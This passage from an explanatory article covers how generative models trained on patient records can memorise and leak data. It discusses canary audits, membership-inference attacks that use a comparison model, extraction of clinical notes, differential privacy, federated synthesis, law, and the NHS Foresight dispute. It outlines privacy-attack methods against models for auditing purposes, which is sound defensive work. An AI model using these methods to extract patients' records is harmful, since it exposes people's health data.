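4. They converted the two scores into a probability for the patient's true label, and then into a memorisation score.

If z(true) is the model's score for the label the patient received and z(other) is its score for the alternative, the probability π and the memorisation score μ are

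π = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z(true) − z(other))))

μ = 2π − 1

Suppose the diabetes patient's label is A, and the model scores A two points higher than B. Then π is 0.88 and μ is 0.76. If the scores are equal, π is 0.5 and μ is 0. If B is two points higher, μ is −0.76. Whether the label is A or B is unrelated to diabetes and heart attacks, so a model that has not memorised the labels should have as many positive values of μ as negative ones.

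The researchers also labelled the held-out patients, whose labels the model never saw. In this table, the AUROC is the chance that the model leans more towards A for a random patient with label A than for one with label B:

| Point in training | AUROC, training patients | AUROC, held-out patients | Average μ, training patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.512 | 0.503 | 0.002 |
| Lowest error | 0.549 | 0.500 | 0.008 |
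| End | 0.548 | 0.498 | 0.008 |

The AUROC of 0.549 is only slightly above the 0.5 expected from chance, but the test included so many patients that the 95% interval, 0.547 to 0.551, excludes 0.5. The model had retained some information about individual patients that medical patterns could not explain. This information would be almost useless to an attacker, because an average μ of 0.008 means that the model gave the true label an average probability of 50.4%.

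Individual scores are more informative than the average. At the point of lowest error, 30,529 training patients had a μ above 0.1 and 22,311 had one below −0.1. The excess of about 8,200 patients is evidence of weak memorisation across many people. Only one patient had a μ above 0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 75% for the true label, and one had a μ below −0.5. If the model had strongly memorised the labels of even 50 patients, the count above 0.5 would have been clearly higher.

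This is the best evidence so far that a transformer trained on a large hospital dataset need not memorise patients strongly, even after hundreds of passes through its data. The evidence is indirect, however, because the canaries were in a separate copy of the model. That copy predicted outcomes such as death and readmission about as well as the original (average AUROC 0.815 compared with 0.817), so the labels probably changed little else.

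### A model built to memorise

A test that finds little memorisation is convincing only if it would have found more had there been more to find. To check this, Stibbe and colleagues trained a model of the same size on just 1,000 patients and continued long after it had stopped improving on other patients. If the batches were full, the model went through those records about 1,100 times.

The canary test detected this. The average μ was 0.969 for training patients, and 979 of the 1,000 scored above 0.5. As the prompt grew longer, the model reconstructed their records with near-perfect accuracy, while its accuracy for held-out patients stayed low and improved only slightly.

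The held-out canary scores were also extreme, with 11,536 patients above 0.5 and 11,588 below −0.5. The model gave high probabilities to labels it had never seen and was wrong about half the time. An auditor therefore cannot take a confident answer as proof of memorisation without checking how often equally confident answers are wrong.

This control shows that the tests detect memorisation when nearly every training patient is memorised, but not that reconstruction would find one memorised patient among 200,000. It also can't show whether the patients with the highest canary scores have the diagnoses that are easiest to extract, because almost every training patient reached the maximum on both measures.

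The full-scale model has about 217 parameters per training patient, and the overfitted one has 49,500. This difference suggests that the risk of memorisation is higher when a model has many parameters per patient. The ratio is only a crude guide, but if a hospital trains a large model on a small disease registry, its ratio may be closer to that of the overfitted model.

### Stronger attacks and other secrets

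The audit suggests that widespread copying is unlikely in this model, but it tested only some attacks, and others might do better. *Quantifying Privacy Risks of Masked Language Models Using Membership Inference Attacks* (2022) shows how much the choice of attack can matter. On ClinicalBERT, a language model for clinical notes, an attack that used only the model's prediction error had an AUROC of 0.662 for telling whether a note was in the training data. Adding a comparison with a second model, PubMedBERT, raised it to 0.900. When the attacks combined all of a patient's notes, the same comparison raised the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.992.

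The second model helps because it provides an estimate of how predictable the note is anyway. Both models find a routine note easy, but only the model trained on a distinctive note finds that one easy too. An auditor could do the same for health records with a model trained on other patients, subtracting one log probability from the other:

excess = log P(record | audited model) − log P(record | comparison model)

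Larger models may also memorise more. Knolle and colleagues found many more exposed patients as their diagnostic models grew, and Comet-L is about twenty times the size of the model that Stibbe and colleagues audited. But Comet-L was also trained on far more patients, which should reduce memorisation. No one has published a canary test at that scale.

A random sample can miss memorised patients if there are few of them. If a model had memorised 50 of 228,508 patients, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 6% of the time, and a sample of 3,000 about half the time. The canary test covers everyone, but it measures whether the model retained a label, which may be easier or harder to retain than a diagnosis.

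*Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), a study of canaries in language models, found that how a canary embeds its secret greatly affects how much the model memorises. Memorisation also rises with the number of repetitions. According to the study, a low risk under one test design should not be treated as evidence of a low risk under another. In the audit by Stibbe and colleagues, each label appears once per record, whereas a chronic diagnosis may appear at dozens of visits.

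Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) found in *The mosaic memory of large language models* that a slightly altered copy of a passage can contribute up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. The record of a patient who has dialysis three times a week contains a long series of nearly identical visits. If health record models behave in the same way, the details of those visits could be much easier to extract than the single label at the end of the record.

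### Language models trained on clinical notes

Research on clinical text has found more obvious leaks. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2026, fine-tuned two language models with 8 billion parameters on the records of 10,000 inpatients at Yale New Haven Health. They prompted the models with the start of each record and counted how often the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it. For one of the models, Med-Llama-3, the shares were:

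| Length of prompt | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| 200 tokens | 1.03% | 22.27% |
| 500 tokens | 8.82% | 30.52% |

The other model reproduced 3,192 items of protected health information, including 2,212 dates or ages and 901 names. The researchers had left identifiers in the records to see how many the model would reproduce.

These rates cannot be compared directly with the reconstruction gap of 0.6 to 0.7 points, because notes contain names and personal phrasing that coded records lack, and because the baseline here is the same model before fine-tuning, not held-out patients. Fine-tuning teaches a model the hospital's standard phrases, so 30 tokens of standard phrasing could match the note of someone who was never in the training data. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) therefore separates text that reveals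 something about a patient from wording that many notes share. It also points out that such tests assume an attacker who already has the beginning of the patient's note.

In both studies, memorisation increased while the model's error on held-out patients was still falling. In the Yale experiment, memorisation had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but the error kept falling until the seventh. In the audit by Stibbe and colleagues, canary recovery rose until the error reached its lowest point, then levelled off. Many developers stop training at that point to prevent overfitting, but the model will already have memorised some of its training data.

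## Reducing leakage and deciding on release

Memorisation begins before the error on held-out patients reaches its lowest point, so a developer who wants less memorisation has to stop training earlier and accept somewhat worse forecasts. The developer could choose when to stop by plotting the recovery of canary labels alongside the held-out error and looking for a point where the model already predicts well but recovery is still low.

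Removing duplicate records also helps, since repetition makes memorisation more likely. A patient may appear twice because two hospitals treated her under different numbers. This is one reason to link records across health systems, as Waxler and colleagues describe for Cosmos. Duplicates can also distort privacy tests that compare training patients with held-out ones. If one copy of a record is in the training data and the other is held out, training on the first will also improve the model's predictions for the second, and the comparison will understate memorisation.

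Some repetition is genuine and has to stay. Many patients have one visit and one common diagnosis, and deleting all but one of their identical records would make that diagnosis look rare. A dialysis patient's hundreds of similar visits are also genuine. Neither of these measures puts a limit on what the model can reveal about a particular patient.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy does set such a limit. Suppose M is a training procedure that involves some randomness, D is a set of patients' records, and D′ is the same set with one patient added or removed. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

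P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

If δ is zero and ε is 1, no result can be more than 2.7 times as likely with the invented diabetes patient's record as without it. An attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that her record was in the training data can never become more than 73% sure:

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Highest certainty, starting from 50% | Highest certainty, starting from 1% |
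|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

The limit holds against attacks not yet invented and against attackers who know every other patient's record. It also covers everything the model produces, so a hospital can generate any number of synthetic records without weakening it. It does not stop the neighbour from guessing that a heart patient has depression, because that guess would work just as well if the model had not been trained on her record.

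The δ term is a small allowance for failure. It needs to be far below 1/n, where n is the number of patients, because a program that published one random patient's entire record would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/n, even at ε = 0. For the 228,508 patients in the audit by Stibbe and colleagues, 1/n is about 0.000004.

The usual way to train a neural network with this guarantee is DP-SGD. *PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), which introduces a private generator for tables, gives its ingredients as clipping, random noise and a running account of the privacy spent. At each training step, the computer does the following:

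1. For each patient in the batch, it calculates the gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to adjust every parameter to predict that patient's record better.
2. It clips the gradient, which means shrinking it to a maximum length C if it is longer.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise to every parameter.
4. It divides by the number of patients in the batch, B, and updates the model.

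In symbols, with gᵢ for patient i's gradient and σ for the amount of noise, the update is

(1/B) × ( Σᵢ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ), where the noise for each parameter has a standard deviation of σC

Clipping limits how much one patient's data can change the model, and the noise masks the remaining change. Unusual patients tend to have the largest gradients, so clipping most reduces the influence of the records that the model fits worst.

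The noise makes large models harder to train. The model in the audit has 49.5 million parameters. With 512 patients per batch and both σ and C set to 1, the average of the patient gradients for a model of that size has a length of at most 1, while the noise has a length of about √49,500,000/512, or 14. Much of the noise cancels out over thousands of steps, and a batch of 16,384 patients would cut its length to 0.4, but a small hospital may not have enough patients for batches of that size.

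Developers also have to protect each patient's whole record, not just pieces of it. The longest record in the ETHOS data has 221,122 tokens, which fill 108 context windows. If developers clip the gradient for each window separately and report ε = 1, the guarantee for that patient could be as weak as ε = 108.

Little published evidence shows how much quality transformers that generate health records lose under differential privacy. *PATE-TabTransGAN* notes that recent transformer generators for tables, such as TabMT, lack a formal privacy guarantee. Ballyk and colleagues used data on chronic kidney disease to test DP-TimeGAN, a private GAN that generates longitudinal health records, at different values of the privacy parameter ε. They found that predictions and fidelity both improved as the guarantee weakened, and concluded that each clinical use would need its own ε.

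Figures for chest X-rays suggest that the loss can be severe. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic image generators, includes these results for DP-SGD on the CheXpert dataset. The third column is the share of training images that the attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of other images:

| ε | Attack AUROC | Training images identified | AUROC of a classifier trained on the synthetic images |
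|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.523 | 2.0% | 0.529 |
| 50 | 0.542 | 3.0% | 0.551 |
| 100 | 0.567 | 3.6% | 0.547 |
| 1,000 | 0.643 | 6.0% | 0.605 |

At ε = 10, both the attacker and the classifier did little better than guessing. The formal limit at that setting would have allowed an attacker near certainty, so this attack fell far short of the worst case. X-rays are much harder to generate than lists of codes, so the loss in classifier performance could well be smaller for health records.

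### Limits on access

A hospital can also control access to the model without changing it. The software can hide the token probabilities, record every query, and cap the number of continuations for one history. A cap works best against weak memorisation. With 20 continuations, the neighbour could not tell a 35% chance of depression from a 33% chance, but could probably tell it from a 4% chance. The cap also limits legitimate users, since a precise forecast of a rare event may need thousands of continuations.

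The strictest arrangement is a secure environment where approved researchers work on the data and nothing leaves without a check. This makes an outside attack much harder, but the people inside still have to be trustworthy, and other hospitals can benefit from the model only if they can use it there.

### Sending weights instead of records

Hospitals that may not pool their records could pool what their models have learned. Renc, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Timeline Synthesis*, propose a method with four steps:

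1. Each hospital converts its records into ETHOS tokens and trains its own transformer.
2. It sends the model's weights to a central server, once.
3. The server uses each hospital's model to generate synthetic patients.
4. The server trains a global model on all the synthetic patients and sends it to any hospital that wants it.

In ordinary federated learning, hospitals exchange updates with the server over many rounds, so sending the weights once saves a lot of coordination. The researchers tested the idea by dividing MIMIC-IV into a "big" hospital with 80% of the training patients and a "small" one with 20%:

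| Training data | Billing category, accuracy | Readmission, AUROC | Intensive care, AUROC | Death in hospital, AUROC | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big, real | 0.740 | 0.771 | 0.913 | 0.916 | 1.000 |
| Big, synthetic | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.899 | 0.909 | 0.813 |
| Big and small, both synthetic | 0.638 | 0.746 | 0.898 | 0.880 | 0.792 |
| Small, real | 0.504 | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.893 | 0.540 |
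| Small, real, plus big, synthetic | 0.687 | 0.758 | 0.906 | 0.903 | 0.892 |

Renc and colleagues conclude that synthetic records from a large hospital can substantially help a small one, whose overall score rises from 0.540 to 0.892. But that score gives most weight to the tasks with the narrowest margins of error, and in practice it almost exactly follows the score on one task, choosing a billing category from nearly 800. That task clearly benefits from more data. For readmission, intensive care and death, adding the synthetic records changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less.

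Pooling synthetic records from both hospitals worked no better than using those from the big hospital alone. On all three AUROC tasks, a small hospital would have done slightly better with its own real records than with the pooled synthetic ones. This test was unfavourable to the method because both "hospitals" drew their patients from the same building in Boston, so the second added little new information. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026) uses a more realistic setting, with intensive care patients from three actual health systems: 22,000 from the University of Chicago, 65,758 from Northwestern Medicine and 34,495 from MIMIC-IV.

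Renc and colleagues also state that sending only weights gives strong privacy guarantees. They report no attack on the models and did not train them with differential privacy, so the claim rests on records staying in the hospital and on the tokens being coarse. But weights can leak information about the training records, and whoever runs the server has each hospital's full model. The attacks by Yao and colleagues were much more successful with access to the full model than with synthetic records alone.

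The smallest hospitals probably face the greatest risk of leakage. Renc and colleagues gave every hospital the same size of model, and the model at a third hospital, which had 10% of the patients, overfitted so badly that it could not generate sensible records. A hospital could train with differential privacy before sending its weights, and the guarantee would then cover anything the server did with them. But the noise added during training would harm the models at the smallest hospitals most.

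### Patients with rare diseases

Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, and a model trained without her record would include the disease by chance in one out of 1,000 synthetic files. Under differential privacy with ε = 1, a model trained with her record may include it in at most 2.7 out of 1,000 files, apart from the tiny allowance δ. This protects her by keeping her disease out of nearly every file, but it also means researchers can't use the files to study the disease. No better algorithm can change that, because the limit follows from the definition of differential privacy.

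With 1,000 such patients the conflict mostly disappears, since the file can reflect what they have in common without depending on any one of them. With a number in between, such as five, a generator that faithfully reproduces the patients' unusual histories will expose them, but smoothing them into typical patients will mislead researchers. Jiang, Domingues and Mendes (2025), in *Synthetic data in medical imaging within the EHDS*, warn that re-identification is more likely with rare diseases and that the noise of differential privacy can distort groups that are already small.

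Generators lose rare diseases even without added noise. In the federated experiment, code frequencies matched the real data with an R² of 0.999, but the number of different diagnosis tokens fell from 2,880 to 2,577. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, it fell to 2,202. A temperature of 1.1 restored many of the missing tokens, but the records then had 42% more tokens than the real ones.

Using a broader code can help researchers who study a rare disease if the exact subtype doesn't matter. Combining data from many hospitals can increase the number of patients from five to several hundred. Otherwise, these researchers are better off analysing the real records in a secure environment.

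### What the law requires

Neither the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) nor the American health privacy law, HIPAA, sets a technical test for synthetic data. The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, but data are anonymous only if nobody could identify a person from them by means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. Jiang and colleagues point out that synthetic data have no legal definition and countries differ on what counts as reasonable.

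The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, whether a model trained on personal data is itself anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB answered that regulators must decide case by case. For a model to count as anonymous, the chance of extracting personal data about the people in the training set, either directly from the model or through queries, must be insignificant "for any data subject". A model with an average attack score near 0.5 would therefore not count as anonymous if a few patients were fully exposed.

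The EDPB accepts that a public model may need tougher testing than one that only employees can use. It lists differential privacy and steps to limit overfitting among the measures that regulators should consider. It also wants developers to record how they tested the model, who tested it, and the ratio of training data to parameters. It adds that passing a test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks in that test. A developer who cannot document a claim of anonymity may be in breach of the GDPR for that reason alone.

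The opinion does not analyse the separate restrictions on health data, which the GDPR treats as a special category. Under the opinion, a hospital that uses someone else's model that still contains personal data should assess whether the developer obtained and used those data lawfully.

HIPAA offers two routes to de-identification. Under Safe Harbor, an organisation removes 18 kinds of identifier, including names and all parts of dates except the year, and must not know of any way to identify a person from what remains. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert concludes and documents that the risk of identification is very small. Synthetic records can easily satisfy the Safe Harbor list, since they contain no names, but still reproduce one patient's unique sequence of diagnoses and the gaps between them. Expert Determination suits synthetic records better because the expert can consider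 attack results, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for "very small".

In the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) advises that pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces the person's name, are still personal data, and that anonymising personal data counts as processing them. A hospital therefore needs a lawful basis to train a generator even if the output is anonymous. Official bodies are cautious about release. According to *It does what it says on the tin* (2026), ADR UK, a publicly funded body that helps researchers use government data, recommends low-fidelity synthetic data. Data providers make these from published lists of codes and ranges, or from the distribution of each variable separately, without trying to preserve the links between variables. NHS England has released hospital data of this kind. Such files are useful for writing and testing software, but they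 can contain implausible combinations, like the independent draws that gave insulin to people without diabetes.

### The dispute over NHS Foresight

The national version of Foresight ran into trouble without any sign of a leak. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on de-identified data from about 57 million people in England, covering more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023. The data and the trained model stay in NHS England's secure environment, and the companies that supply the computing power have no access to either.

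Some of the data came from family doctors (GPs), who had supplied it for research on Covid-19. In early June 2025, the joint IT committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said it had not known that anyone was using the data to train an AI model. It asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. The chair of the RCGP (2025) said GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond its scope. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that NHS England agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review. NHS England also defended the project, saying that a group representing GPs had reviewed the data sharing agreement.

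The campaign group medConfidential disputes that this was enough. Its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), quotes minutes that date the GP group's discussions to June 2020 and July 2021. Foresight began in 2023, under an agreement for a wider programme on Covid-19 and heart disease. Both accounts could be accurate if the GPs' representatives reviewed the wider programme but never saw Foresight.

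The reported objection was about permission, and no one has shown that Foresight revealed a patient's data. medConfidential argues that the training data were identifiable, because the dates on which a woman gave birth to three or more children are almost certainly unique to her and can be used to find the rest of her record. ZME Science reports that Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, accepted that it is very hard to be completely certain that nobody could be identified in such rich data. The secure environment is a strong defence against that risk, but it does not resolve the GPs' question about permission.

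NHS England's page on Foresight, last edited on 14 July 2025, lists the project as "currently paused". In September 2025 the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight, according to its disclosure log, ICO's *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025). medConfidential's later post, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), states that the team has still not submitted the project for approval. It adds that a 2026 preprint contains no results because the team had not asked for any to be checked for release before the pause. If so, outsiders cannot judge how well the model forecasts or how much it has memorised.

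### A procedure for release

Permission comes first, because a technical test cannot supply it later. Canaries and held-out patients also need planning before training starts. A hospital could work in this order:

1. Confirm that the approvals cover training a generative model and the planned release, not just research in general. Tell the people who supplied the data, and respect the opt-outs that apply.
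2. Write down what outsiders will receive, what they may already know about a patient, and how much risk is acceptable. No agreed threshold exists, so the hospital should fix its own before it sees any results.
3. Merge duplicate patients, set aside held-out patients, and plan a second copy of the model with canaries.
4. Train the model, with differential privacy if nobody will be able to recall the release. Report ε, δ and whether the guarantee covers whole patients.
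5. Test usefulness and clinical plausibility on the final version, after any filtering, with separate results for rare diseases and small groups.
6. Attack that same version. Compare training patients with held-out ones, look at the most exposed individuals as well as the average, and show that the attack works on a model built to memorise.
7. Have someone outside the development team decide, and set a date for repeating the attacks if the model stays in use.

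The evidence for steps 4 and 6 should depend on what the hospital releases:

| | Public dataset | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks to try first | Searches for close copies and for codes that only one patient has; membership and attribute inference from the file | Prompts from training and held-out patients' histories, under the limits that users will face | All of these without limits, plus attacks that use exact probabilities and a comparison model |
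| Differential privacy | Expected for detailed trajectories | Useful, but access limits can do part of the work | Essential, for whole patients and with a small ε |
| Control after release | None once others have copied the file | Query logs, caps and the option to shut the model down | None once others have downloaded the model |

A hosted model that informs patients' care also needs a calibration check at each hospital that uses it. If open weights fail the attack tests, the hospital may be able to host the model or keep it in a secure environment. If a detailed dataset fails, the hospital can publish a low-fidelity version for software testing and let researchers run their final analysis on the real records.
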